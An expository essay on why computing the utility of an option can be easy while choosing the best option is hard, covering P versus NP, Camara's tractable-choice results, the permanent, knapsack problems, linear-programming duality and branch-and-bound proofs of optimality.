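# Computing Utility and Choosing the Best Option: Why One Can Be Easy and the Other Hard

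## Scoring one option and choosing among many

Scoring a single option and finding the best of all the options are different computational tasks, and the second can be far harder. This can happen whenever an option consists of many smaller decisions. Suppose a city council must fund or refuse each of sixty proposed road projects. A clerk can write the problem down in about sixty lines, one per project, but every combination of yes and no is a different plan. Each extra project doubles the number of plans, so n projects give 2^n plans, and sixty projects give about 1.15 quintillion. If the council has a traffic model that scores any plan, running it once may take no noticeable time, but running it on every plan, at a billion plans a second, would take about 36 years. Ten more projects would raise that to about 37,000 years, and a computer a thousand times faster would only bring it back to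 about 37 years.

An *option* is one complete thing that a decision-maker could pick, here a full list of sixty yeses and noes. The *menu* is the set of all options available in one decision. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for better. *Scoring* means computing that number for a given option, and *choosing* means finding an option in the menu with the highest score. When an option's outcome depends on chance, economists call the option a lottery and score it by its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, a lottery with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 2 scores 4.4.

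The thirty-six years is only how long the crudest method takes, so it does not prove that the council's problem is hard. If no project affected the value of any other and the budget were unlimited, the council could consider each project separately and finish after sixty judgements. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, was developed to answer questions such as whether a shortcut exists when the projects do interact.

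### Polynomial and exponential time

Complexity theorists judge a method by how its running time grows as the input gets longer. For a choice, the input is the menu, and its *description length* is the number of symbols needed to write it down. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as n^2 or n^3 for length n. It runs in exponential time if each addition to the input multiplies the number of steps, as with 2^n. At n = 60, n^3 is 216,000, while 2^n is 1.15 quintillion, the figure from the council example.

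A problem is usually called *tractable* if some method solves it in polynomial time. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, the economist Modibo Camara (2021) applies this standard to decision-makers, though he admits it is generous. A method needing n^100 steps counts as polynomial, though nobody could run it, and people struggle even with polynomial-time tasks as simple as adding a very long column of figures. He likes the standard because it does not require knowing how fast the decision-maker thinks. As a problem grows, an exponential method becomes impractical for a child and, at slightly larger sizes, for an expert with a supercomputer.

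The drawback of this standard is that it can't measure how hard it is to choose from a single menu. Camara points out that for one fixed menu, an algorithm can memorize the best option and print it. Saying that choosing is hard therefore means that no single algorithm can find the best option from every menu of a certain kind in polynomial time.

The problem arises when a short description stands for a very large menu. If the menu instead lists its options one by one, the description grows with the number of options, so trying them all takes polynomial time as long as each score is quick to compute. Under that condition, a shopper given a list of three lotteries can score each one and compare them, whatever her utility function.

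### Vast menus that are easy anyway

Choosing the best option may be easy even when there are too many options to score one by one. Suppose a driver wants the quickest route from the south-west corner of a street grid to the north-east corner, and the grid is thirty blocks wide and thirty deep. If she heads only north or east, she has about 118 quadrillion routes to choose from, each sixty blocks long, yet she could find the best one with pencil and paper. She can enter any junction only from the west or from the south. If she knows the quickest time to each of those two neighbouring junctions, she can add the time for the last block to each and keep the smaller sum, which is the quickest time to the new junction. She works outward from the start until she has done this for all 961 junctions, and the time she gets for the north-east corner is the quickest possible. The method works because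 a quickest route contains quickest routes to all the junctions along it, so each comparison rules out a huge number of routes without her having to examine them.

Sorting is another case. Twenty names have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, but a standard method alphabetizes them with fewer than seventy comparisons.

Suppose an engineer wants the cheapest set of cables that connects a number of towns. Fast methods for this have existed for decades, and in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports a new one, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. If the engineer instead wants the shortest tour that visits every town and returns to the start, this is the travelling salesman problem. The best exact methods for it still take roughly 2^n steps for n towns,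 as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The tour problem is harder even though it has fewer options to choose from: twenty towns allow about 6 × 10^16 tours, compared with 2.6 × 10^23 ways to lay the cables without a redundant link.

### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theorists write *P* for the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. The driver's problem is in P. The class *NP* collects the problems whose proposed solutions anyone can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. The philosopher Christopher Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, uses the jigsaw puzzle as his example: putting a large one together may require a painstaking search, but a glance at the finished picture shows whether the pieces are in the right places. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic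 polynomial", and not, as one might guess, for "non-polynomial". Everything in P is also in NP.)

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, so "which option is best?" becomes "does the menu contain an option that scores at least 100?" If someone says yes and produces the option, scoring it once is enough to check the claim, so the question is in NP whenever scoring is quick. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P, that is, whether solutions that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly.

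Theorists compare problems using *reductions*. A reduction quickly translates one problem into another, so that a fast method for the second would give a fast method for the first. For example, suppose a host wants to invite as many people as possible who are all strangers to each other, and she has a program that finds the largest group of people who all know each other. She takes the list of who knows whom, swaps the acquainted and unacquainted pairs, and runs the program on the altered list. The group it returns is a largest group of strangers.

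A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, so it is at least as hard as any of them. Finding the largest group of mutual friends is NP-hard. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow imagines a manager at Meta asking an engineer for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The engineer has the entire friendship network, but nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying all the groups of 300.

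The friendship problem can be restated as choosing which of n people to include in a group. A group's score is its size if everyone in it knows everyone else, and zero otherwise. With sixty people, scoring a group takes at most 1,770 look-ups, one per pair. But a polynomial-time method for choosing the top-scoring group could be used, through reductions, to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Good software can handle sixty people without much trouble because it rules out most groups without examining them. As n grows, however, the running time of every method found so far eventually exceeds any polynomial in n on the worst networks.

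### Where the idea comes from

Worries about limited computation entered economics before these definitions existed. From the 1950s onward, Herbert Simon argued that people lack the computing capacity that theories of rational choice assume, and that they settle for options that are good enough. Complexity theory later provided a way to measure the shortfall. Mole traces it to Alan Cobham, who argued in 1965 that the difficulty of computing a function is a property of the function itself, whatever machine is used. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently found problems to which every problem in NP reduces. Richard Karp added more in 1972, and by Fortnow's count tens of thousands of problems are now known to be equivalent in this way.

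Economists took up the tools piecemeal, and their use did not become widespread. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein modelled the players of repeated games as very simple machines. In 2009, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues gave evidence that it is hard to compute a Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction of how players in a game behave. In a short 2023 essay, *Tractable Choice*, Camara complains that economists consistently insist that choices in their models be rational but are "less diligent" about asking whether anyone could carry those choices out.

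### Camara's distinction

The decision-maker in Camara's 2021 paper faces many decisions at once, like a shopper choosing among hundreds of products or an investor with dozens of assets, and ranks risky options, called lotteries, by expected utility. Camara calls a utility function *efficiently computable* if an algorithm can calculate the utility of any given outcome, to within a chosen margin of error, in time polynomial in the number of decisions and in one divided by the margin. He warns that calculating the utility of a given outcome is "very different from being able to choose the best lottery" from a large set. Typical utility functions are efficiently computable whether or not anyone can maximize them.

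His argument depends on separating scoring an option from choosing among many. If scoring each outcome required solving an NP-hard problem, even choosing between two options would be intractable, and we would learn nothing about the difficulty of choosing itself from a proof that choosing was hard in that case. The interesting cases are those where each option is easy to score but the best one is still infeasible to find.

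Camara also shows that although someone who can score quickly cannot always choose quickly, anyone who can choose quickly can score quickly, because utility can be measured from choices. The decision-maker chooses between receiving an outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. She takes the certain outcome when p is low and the lottery when p is high. The value of p at which she switches is the outcome's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten of these two-option choices, each halving the remaining range, determine it to within about a thousandth.

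If P ≠ NP, being able to score any option efficiently does not guarantee being able to choose the best one efficiently. The friendship problem is one example, and Camara proves the same for every utility function that treats the decisions interchangeably and is not a sum of one term per decision. For the sums, his proof that choosing is tractable relies on efficient computability, because the shopper takes each decision separately but must still score the options for it.

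Camara uses reductions again to answer the objection that shoppers are not computers. If some shopper could pick the best basket every time under one of the hard utility functions, researchers could translate their own unsolved problems into shopping menus and read the answers off her purchases. He says that would be a surprising and important result. The reply is good, but it defends only the claim that people cannot always optimize and leaves open what they do instead.

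### The standing of P versus NP

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so most proofs that a choice problem is hard depend on assuming it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as open on 3 December 2026. On the same day, Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In late November, Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists shared the belief.

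Aaronson's figure had been changing because AI systems were settling related questions. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition joins three variables or their negations by "or". Under the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and Aaronson went from 97% to 95%. In November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and he went up to 96%. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this does not settle P ≠ NP. The theorem limits only computations built from addition and multiplication, which may be much weaker than computation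 in general.

The October result does not refute P ≠ NP, because the new algorithms still take longer than polynomial time. It also changes nothing in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow observes that the result does not help with the travelling salesman problem either, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

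It does matter for theorems that assume more than P ≠ NP, including one of Camara's. His result for utility functions that treat all decisions alike needs only P ≠ NP, so it is unaffected. But his extension to other utility functions assumes a stricter form of the exponential time hypothesis that is now known to be false. The proof therefore no longer establishes its conclusion, although the conclusion may well be true.

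Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave some practical questions open. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that if P ≠ NP, software could still work well on the problems people care about.

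## Describing the options and checking the cost of scoring one

Complexity theorists measure computing time against the length of the input, so a decision can count as easy or hard depending on how someone writes it down. *The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2021) shows this with a shopper who wants the best set of products she can afford. If she has a table that lists every affordable set with its utility, she reads down it and keeps the highest entry. The time she needs grows in proportion to the table's length, so her problem counts as very easy. If she instead has a formula that gives the utility of any set, her problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP).

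The table doesn't help her in practice, because the work only moves from choosing to preparing it. If she could afford any combination of sixty products, the table would have 2^60 rows, and filling it in would take as long as scoring every combination.

A list of parts can be as compact as a formula. In another version of the problem, which is also NP-complete, the shopper is buying electronic devices and has a list of each one's price and features, such as phone calls, email or music. Her utility is 1 if her purchases together cover every feature, and 0 otherwise. With n devices and m features, the list has n × m tick boxes and describes 2^n possible purchases.

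Gilboa and colleagues think that formulas and lists are closer to what people have in their heads. In their example, John spends a little over $3 every morning on a coffee and a newspaper, and complains that he can't afford the extra $99 a month for a car. Mary points out that he could if he gave up both, and he buys the car. Mary told him no new facts, so if John had a full table in his head, he would already have compared the two ways of spending the money.

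Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, make a similar complaint about Leonard Savage's decision theory, which assumes that people can rank all their options. It is unclear how people would store a ranking that exists before the decision, or why, if they construct it on the spot, they would rank options they are never going to pick. A typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items. The number of rows in a table of all the baskets containing at most one of each would be about 12,000 digits long.

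### Short descriptions of large menus

Camara's results concern *product menus*, where a decision-maker makes several separate decisions, each with its own short list of choices, and every combination is allowed. Suppose a farmer must pick a crop for each of twenty fields. Each field suits three crops, and the harvest depends on which of ten kinds of weather the season brings. In Camara's notation, n is the number of decisions (20 fields), k is the number of choices in each (3 crops), and m is the number of chance events that matter (10 kinds of weather).

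The farmer can describe the whole menu by writing down the yield of each crop on each field in each kind of weather. That takes n × m × k numbers, here 600, plus the ten weather probabilities. The menu contains k^n planting plans, here about 3.5 billion. An eleventh kind of weather would add sixty yields and no plans, but another field would add only thirty yields and triple the number of plans. This is why Camara identifies n as the bottleneck. Listing every plan would also be repetitive, since each pairing of a crop with a field would appear in more than a billion of them.

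We also have to specify which menus the decision-maker must handle. Camara shows that memorizing the answers works for any finite list of menus. If a fast method sometimes chooses badly, we can add an instruction for each menu on the list that specifies which option to print. The new method still runs in polynomial time and chooses correctly from every menu on the list. A claim that choosing is hard therefore has to cover an infinite family of menus, such as all yield tables for any number of fields.

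Economists therefore also can't treat time just as they treat money, because a budget removes options from a menu and a time limit doesn't. For any one menu, some algorithm outputs the best option immediately. Camara concludes that "maximizing expected utility subject to a time limit" has no clear meaning unless we also say which algorithm the person is running.

Even a menu of two options can be hard to choose from if it is described in a convoluted way. In an example that Camara credits to Ehud Kalai, an investor can accept or refuse a share in a holding company. If the company lists what each subsidiary will earn in each event, her choice is simple. But suppose it tells her only that profits will be high if a certain travelling salesman problem has a route of a given length, and low otherwise. She technically has all the information, but she can't work out what the share is worth without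 solving an NP-hard problem. Camara rules this out by assuming that every menu is described in a plain, systematic form. This assumption makes his hardness results more convincing, because the difficulty can't be due to the wording.

### What counts as cheap scoring

In Camara's model an outcome x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each decision. Utility, like temperature, has no natural zero or unit, so he first puts it on a standard scale:

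u_n(x) = (u(x) − u(0,…,0)) / (u(1,…,1) − u(0,…,0))

A utility function is *efficiently computable* if some algorithm can approximate u_n(x) to within any margin ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. This requirement is lenient because the time may grow with 1/ε, so each extra decimal place can take ten times as much work, or more. An algorithm that quickly gives two or three decimals but would take impractically long to give twenty still meets it. Such an algorithm may fail to distinguish two options whose scores are very close.

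The definition covers outcomes, and a risky option has many possible outcomes. To score one planting plan, the farmer works out its utility in each of the ten kinds of weather, weights each result by the probability of that weather, and adds them up. This takes ten times as much computation as scoring one outcome, which is still easy, but only because his description lists the kinds of weather one by one.

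Suppose the risk is flooding instead, and each field floods or stays dry independently of the others. Twenty probabilities now describe the risk completely, but there are about a million combinations of wet and dry fields, and sixty fields would have 2^60. If the farmer cares only about the average total harvest, he can ignore the combinations and add up the average for each field, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If he cares about the chance that the harvest will cover his debts, he needs the total probability of all the combinations in which it does. Nobody knows an exact method that is fast for every list of yields.

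### Counting and the permanent

The farmer's second question is a counting problem with weights. The class #P ("sharp P") consists of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Each is at least as hard as the corresponding NP problem, because anyone who knows the number of solutions also knows whether there are any.

The standard example is the *permanent*. Suppose a manager has n workers and n jobs, and assigns one worker to each job by drawing lots. She has a square table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. Each way of picking one entry from every row without using a column twice gives a product of the picked entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Each product is 1 if every worker gets a job they can do and 0 otherwise, so the permanent counts the successful assignments. If success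 is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of drawing lots is the permanent divided by n!, the number of possible assignments. For example, if Ana and Ben can each do jobs 1 and 2 while Carla can do only job 3, two of the six assignments succeed and the expected utility is one third.

The determinant from linear algebra is the same sum, except that half the products carry a minus sign. In the example, the two successful products cancel, so the determinant is 0. This cancelling makes determinants much easier to compute, and standard methods do so in polynomial time. But as Fortnow recounts on Computational Complexity, Leslie Valiant showed that computing the permanent is as hard as any problem in #P, even when every entry is 0 or 1. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2^n steps.

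The manager's job would be easier if she could pick the assignment herself. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes the same task as pairing off n men and n women so that both people in each couple are willing to date each other. Brute force would examine n! pairings, but a method taught in introductory algorithms courses finds a successful one in polynomial time, if one exists. So she can quickly choose the best of the n! assignments, but has no quick way to compute exactly how good leaving it to chance would be.

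She can still estimate the chance of success by simulating the draw ten thousand times and counting the successes. Her estimate will usually be within about one percentage point of the true chance, however many workers there are. That is good enough for Camara's standard if we let the algorithm use random numbers and occasionally be wrong, but it isn't useful for comparing very small chances. With sixty workers who can each do half the jobs, the chance of success is typically around one in a quintillion, so she will count no successes for almost any such table. Better sampling methods exist for permanents, but not every counting problem can have one unless NP problems are easy for randomized algorithms, because a method that could always reliably distinguish a tiny count from zero could be used to solve every NP problem.

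### What the proofs of VP ≠ VNP add

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 are about computing the permanent with *algebraic circuits*. These circuits start from the entries of the table and some constants, then only add and multiply, reusing intermediate results freely. VP is the class of polynomials that such circuits can compute with polynomially many operations, where the degree and number of variables are also polynomially bounded. The determinant is in VP. VNP consists of sums of exponentially many terms, each given by a polynomial in VP, and the permanent is among the hardest polynomials in VNP.

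Anthropic's proof shows that circuits for the permanent need at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's proof gives 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson reports. Both bounds are more than polynomial, because n^a equals 2^(a log n), and c(log n)^(4/3) and c(log n)^(5/4) both eventually exceed a log n, however large a is. They do so slowly, though, and both bounds are still far below the 2^n operations of the best known circuits.

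The theorem means that the manager can't compute the score of her draw exactly, for tables of every size, by adding and multiplying the entries polynomially many times. Nor can she rewrite the permanent as the determinant of a somewhat larger table, which was Valiant's original question. She might still find a fast method of another kind. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) points out that an algebraic circuit has to give the right formula whatever numbers go into it, whereas her table contains only zeros and ones. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, observes that if P = NP, there must be some way of using the individual bits of the input that is faster than adding and multiplying.

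Fortnow confirms that nobody knows whether ordinary computers can solve #P problems in polynomial time. The claim that the draw is hard to score therefore still rests on the assumption that they can't. This assumption is safer than P ≠ NP, because counting must be hard if P ≠ NP and could be hard even if P = NP.

### Two actions and a hard signal

Scoring can also take a lot of computation because the decision-maker has to work out the probabilities from evidence. In 1990 Gregory Cooper showed that exact inference is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are compact diagrams of how uncertain quantities influence one another. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximate inference can be NP-hard too. Liu (2026) asks in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* whether the difficulty remains if a decision-maker needs only the right action, not the probabilities.

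Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a drug. Approving is worth 10 if the drug is safe and 1 if it isn't, while rejecting is worth 4 if it is safe and 5 if it isn't. Approving is therefore better whenever the probability that the drug is safe exceeds 40%. The regulator has a test result and a program that describes exactly how the laboratory produces results from the drug's true state and some random bits. But nobody has told her how likely this result is for a safe drug and for an unsafe one.

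Liu proves that no polynomial-time method picks the better action in every such case, unless one action is best in every state or P = PP. PP contains the problem of deciding whether more than half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a given formula. It includes all of NP, so assuming P ≠ PP is safer than assuming P ≠ NP. Liu encodes the formula in the test. With the regulator's numbers, a certain test result could leave the probability of safety at 39% if no assignment satisfies the formula, rising in proportion to the share that do, up to 41% if all do. Approving is then right exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, so a regulator who always acted correctly would be solving the PP problem. The construction needs only two actions, two states and two possible test results.

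A mistake in that example lowers her score very little, because the two actions are worth almost the same at both 39% and 41%. But Liu finds that settling for less than the best score doesn't make the problem much easier. If the regulator ignores the test and always rejects, she gets at least 40% of the best attainable score whatever the result. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee even slightly more than 40% after every result. The proof uses results that only one state could have produced, but to identify that state she would have to find out whether a formula can be satisfied.

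This second theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the results that the regulator cannot handle may almost never occur. If she only wants to do well on average, and the number of possible results is modest, she can run the laboratory's program many times for a safe drug and many times for an unsafe one, and count how often each result appears. By choosing according to these counts, she can get as close as she likes to the best average, though not exactly to it, with a small risk that her simulations were unrepresentative. The number of runs she needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible results. Liu shows that if the number of possible results is exponential, the regulator cannot in general achieve even a good average, but this needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

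The regulator has only two options to compare, and all the difficulty is in scoring them. Liu contrasts this with Camara's work, where the difficulty comes from the number of options.

### When the score depends on later choices

A real haulage firm can face a problem similar to that of Kalai's contrived holding company. Suppose the firm is deciding whether to buy a depot. The depot is worth more if it allows shorter delivery rounds, and finding the shortest round is a travelling salesman problem. If the depot's value is defined as its value to a firm that always drives the shortest rounds, scoring this one option requires solving a hard choice problem for every day of deliveries.

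The firm probably doesn't need that number. It will drive whatever rounds its software finds, so it can run the software on some typical days, with and without the depot, and compare the costs. This takes little computation and is a better guide to the decision, since a score that assumed perfect routing could make the depot look more or less valuable than it would be to the firm. The same applies to any option whose value depends on what the decision-maker does next. Scoring the option for the person who will make the later choices can take much less computation than scoring it for an ideal decision-maker.

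### Why good choices reveal scores

Bossaerts and colleagues reject economists' frequent defence that nobody needs to calculate expected utilities because the theory only requires people to choose *as if* they had. Someone whose choices always match the answers to an intractable problem has solved that problem, however she made those choices.

Camara's Lemma 4 makes this precise for scores. Suppose a decision-maker's choices always maximize expected utility for some utility function, and an algorithm can produce those choices in polynomial time. If she can also face any menu of two lotteries, which is part of what Camara's 2023 essay calls a "rich set of menus", then her utility function is efficiently computable.

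The proof looks for the switching point that the previous section introduced, where the decision-maker gives up a certain outcome for a lottery between the best and the worst. Instead of halving the range, it runs the choosing algorithm at evenly spaced probabilities of the best outcome. If a shopping basket has a utility of 0.62 and we want it to within 0.1, the algorithm picks the basket up to a probability of 0.6 and the lottery from 0.7 onward, so we report 0.6. (The proof printed in Camara's appendix has the best and worst outcomes the wrong way round, but the argument works once they are swapped.)

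For a margin of ε, this takes about 1/ε menus. Each menu is short and the algorithm handles it in polynomial time, so the total time is polynomial in n and 1/ε, as the definition requires. The proof assumes the best and worst outcomes are known. This assumption is harmless if more of everything is always better, because the best and worst outcomes are then the largest and smallest possible baskets.

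The lemma also works in reverse, so if scoring is intractable, choosing is too, even from menus of two. Suppose the manager could always choose correctly between drawing lots and a lottery with a stated chance of success. We could then narrow down the value of the draw by halving the range of possible values with each choice. With sixty workers, the value is a whole number divided by 60!, so 273 choices would be enough to find the permanent exactly. A manager who always chose correctly between two such options could therefore solve every problem in #P.

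The lemma does need those two-option menus. Camara notes that if a product menu involves no risk, and more is always better, the decision-maker can take the highest item in each decision. Suppose the manager can send each worker on either a basic or a thorough course for each job, all of them free, and wants the resulting table of skill levels to have the largest possible permanent. She can get the best table by picking the thorough course every time, without computing a permanent or comparing two tables. This stops working if the courses cost money and her budget is limited, because she then has to decide which workers' training matters most. It also stops working if one course would be better in some circumstances and the other course in others.

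## Separating a better option, the best option and proof that it is the best

The phrase "easy to check, hard to find", which people often use to sum up NP-hard problems, is ambiguous even when an option's utility is easy to compute. Checking an option can mean computing its utility, deciding whether it is good enough, or deciding whether it is the best. Confirming that an option is the best can be impractical even when it really is the best.

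Suppose a trader walks to market with a pack that holds at most 10 kg, and has six sealed sacks to choose from.

| Sack | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 6 kg | £30 | £5.00 |
| Cinnamon | 5 kg | £24 | £4.80 |
| Ginger | 5 kg | £23 | £4.60 |
| Cloves | 4 kg | £16 | £4.00 |
| Turmeric | 3 kg | £11 | £3.67 |
| Salt | 1 kg | £2 | £2.00 |

This is a *knapsack problem*. The six sacks make 64 combinations, of which 26 are light enough to carry, so she could try them all. With sixty sacks she could not. (There are shortcuts when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are here. What follows about hardness applies to knapsack problems with numbers of any length.)

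### Four questions about the pack

*What is this load worth?* Pepper and cloves weigh 10 kg together and are worth £46. The trader only has to add the values of the goods, so this question is in P.

*Is there a load worth at least £K?* For K = 45 the answer is yes, and the load of pepper and cloves proves it. For K = 48 the answer is no, but no single load can prove that. This threshold question is still in NP, because NP requires short proofs only for "yes" answers. It is also NP-hard.

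The best load is cinnamon and ginger, worth £47. She would have missed it if she had started with pepper, the spice worth most per kilo, because only cloves, turmeric or salt would then have fit. Theorists put the problem of finding the best load in FP^NP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time method could solve with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. In *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a chapter of his textbook on complexity theory, Christos Papadimitriou (1994) proves that the travelling salesman problem is among the hardest in this class, and he lists the knapsack problem as another.

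She may want to know whether the load she is holding is the best. If it is pepper and cloves, she can prove that it isn't by showing that cinnamon and ginger make a better load. If it is cinnamon and ginger, it is the best, but a proof has to show that none of the other 25 loads is better. Questions whose "no" answers have short proofs make up the class *coNP*, and whether a given load is the best is among the hardest questions in that class.

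A different set of goods shows why it can be hard to prove that a load is the best. Suppose the trader has many bags of silver, all worth £1 a gram, and a chest that weighs exactly as much as her pack can hold but is worth £1 less than that weight of silver. The chest is the best load unless some combination of bags fills the pack to the gram. One such combination would be enough to prove that the chest isn't the best, but to prove that it is, she would have to show that no such combination exists. Nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof of this.

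If every best option had a short proof that it was the best, NP and coNP would be the same class. Li and Hai (2026), in *CASP*, state this for every problem in which checking optimality is coNP-hard. Most theorists think the two classes differ. If they were equal, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of apparently harder classes, would collapse into NP. NP ≠ coNP is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP and the trader could answer all four questions quickly, but as far as anyone knows, NP could equal coNP even if P ≠ NP.

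Li and Hai point out that, unless NP = coNP, no polynomial-time algorithm could always give a short proof that a solution is the best, even if it received a perfect prediction of that solution. People can therefore have the best option without knowing that it is the best, as some participants in knapsack experiments did.

### Finding the best load from threshold answers

The trader could find the best load with an adviser who answered only threshold questions. All six sacks together are worth £106, so the best load is worth between £0 and £106. She asks whether any load is worth at least £53, and the adviser says no. She then asks about £26, the middle of the remaining range, and he says yes. Continuing this way, she gets a yes for £39 and £46, a no for £49, a yes for £47 and a no for £48. The best load is therefore worth £47.

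She then decides which sacks to take, one at a time. She sets the pepper aside and asks whether the other five sacks can still make a load worth £47. They can, so she leaves the pepper at home. The remaining sacks can't make such a load without the cinnamon, so she packs it, and she packs the ginger for the same reason. She can still reach £47 without the cloves, the turmeric and the salt, so she leaves those at home too. This took six questions, which brings the total to thirteen.

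If a council with sixty projects knows that every plan is worth a whole number of pounds up to a trillion, it can find the best value with forty questions and a plan that attains it with sixty more. These hundred questions replace a search through 1.15 quintillion plans. Papadimitriou observes that finding the best score takes fewer questions when there are fewer possible scores. For example, the largest group of mutual friends among sixty people has between one and sixty members, so six questions are enough to find its size.

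A polynomial-time method for the threshold question would therefore give one for choosing. The reverse is also true, since anyone who has the best load can compare its value with K. The trader still can't confirm everything the adviser has told her. She can add up the values of the cinnamon and ginger to check that they come to £47, but she has only his word that no load is worth £48.

### Proof for a supervisor

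Edmonds (1965), in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets*, described what would remove the need for trust, six years before Cook's work on NP. He imagined a supervisor who requires an assistant to bring back a best solution together with information that makes it easy to verify that nothing better exists. The assistant "might have to kill himself with work" to find it, but the supervisor's part is easy. (Proof-checking software now plays the supervisor for mathematical proofs that AI systems find.)

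Edmonds showed that one family of problems always allows this. For example, suppose an engineer wants to paint the cables between some towns in as few colours as possible, so that no colour contains a closed loop. If there are five towns, each with a direct cable to every other, there are ten cables. At most four cables can share a colour without forming a loop, so two colours cover at most eight, and she needs a third. Edmonds proved that whenever some number of colours is too few, a count like this on some group of the cables is enough to show it.

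The best-known problems with short proofs of optimality are *linear programs*, in which the score and the limits are both sums of quantities multiplied by fixed rates, and the quantities can be fractions. The trader's problem becomes a linear program if she may open the sacks and take part of their contents. She then fills the pack starting with the spices worth most per kilo, taking all the pepper and 4 kg of the cinnamon, worth £49.20.

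To prove that she can't do better, she imagines charging rent for space in the pack, at £4.80 a kilo. The rent on the pepper would be £28.80, which is £1.20 less than the £30 it is worth. No other spice is worth more than its rent. Any load that fits is therefore worth at most the £48 rent on a full pack plus £1.20, or £49.20, and her load is worth that much.

The rent and the £1.20 surplus form a solution to a second linear program, the *dual*, for finding the lowest bound that such prices can give. Whenever a linear program has a best solution, the dual has one too, and the two totals are equal. According to *CSC 445/545 Notes 3.2*, from a course at the University of Victoria, a supervisor who receives both must check that the proposed solution stays within its limits, that the prices stay within theirs, and that the totals match. This is usually less work than solving the problem.

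In *Approximation Algorithms*, Vazirani (2003) uses duality to prove either answer to a threshold question. With open sacks, the trader's load proves that she can reach £49, and the rent proves that she can't reach £50. The threshold question for linear programs is therefore in both NP and coNP. It is also in P, but short proofs of both answers do not by themselves guarantee a fast method. Edmonds made the same point with his example of a supervisor, who can easily check the assistant's work even if the assistant needs a long time to do it.

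### Bounds on what the trader could be missing

Once the sacks are sealed again, the rent no longer proves that any load is best, but it still gives an upper bound. She could also have chosen any load of sealed sacks when she was able to open them, so none is worth more than £49.20, or £49 since the values are whole pounds. If she has found only pepper and cloves, at £46, she knows she is missing at most £3 and has at least 93% of the best value. She can stop looking without knowing that the best load is worth only £1 more.

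She can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If she packs the pepper, she has 4 kg left, too little for the cinnamon or the ginger. The other spices are worth at most £4 a kilo, so the load is worth at most £46. If she leaves the pepper behind, the most valuable 10 kg she can take are the cinnamon and the ginger, at £47. She has therefore proved that £47 is the best possible without going through all 26 loads.

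This method is called *branch and bound*, and optimization software relies on it heavily. The software keeps track of the value of the best option found so far and a bound that no option can exceed, and it splits cases until the two meet or the user stops it. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that can also write its reasoning to a file for an independent program to check. The steps in the file can include combining inequalities, rounding a bound down when the total must be a whole number, and splitting into cases. The trader did all of these when she charged rent, rounded £49.20 down to £49, and considered the pack with and without pepper.

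Her proof needed two cases. With more sacks, each split can double the number of cases, so the proof can become exponentially long. A proof of optimality always exists, because a list of every load and its value is enough. But if NP ≠ coNP, then no proof system has short proofs of optimality for every menu.

A proof that an option is the best can still be short for some menus. Suppose a city wants to post guards at junctions, at the lowest total cost, so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. If fractions of a guard are allowed, there is a best solution with zero, half or one guard at each junction. Some best placement of whole guards agrees with this solution wherever it has zero or one, so only the junctions with half a guard remain to be decided. Li and Hai show that if the number of these junctions grows only with the logarithm of the total number of junctions, a computer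 can try every possibility and produce a checkable proof in polynomial time.

How often this helps depends on the problem. In Li and Hai's tests, the fractional solution settled enough choices to shrink the guard problem on only 12 of 97 real networks. On all 37 standard problems about where to open facilities to serve customers, a similar test proved which solution was best.

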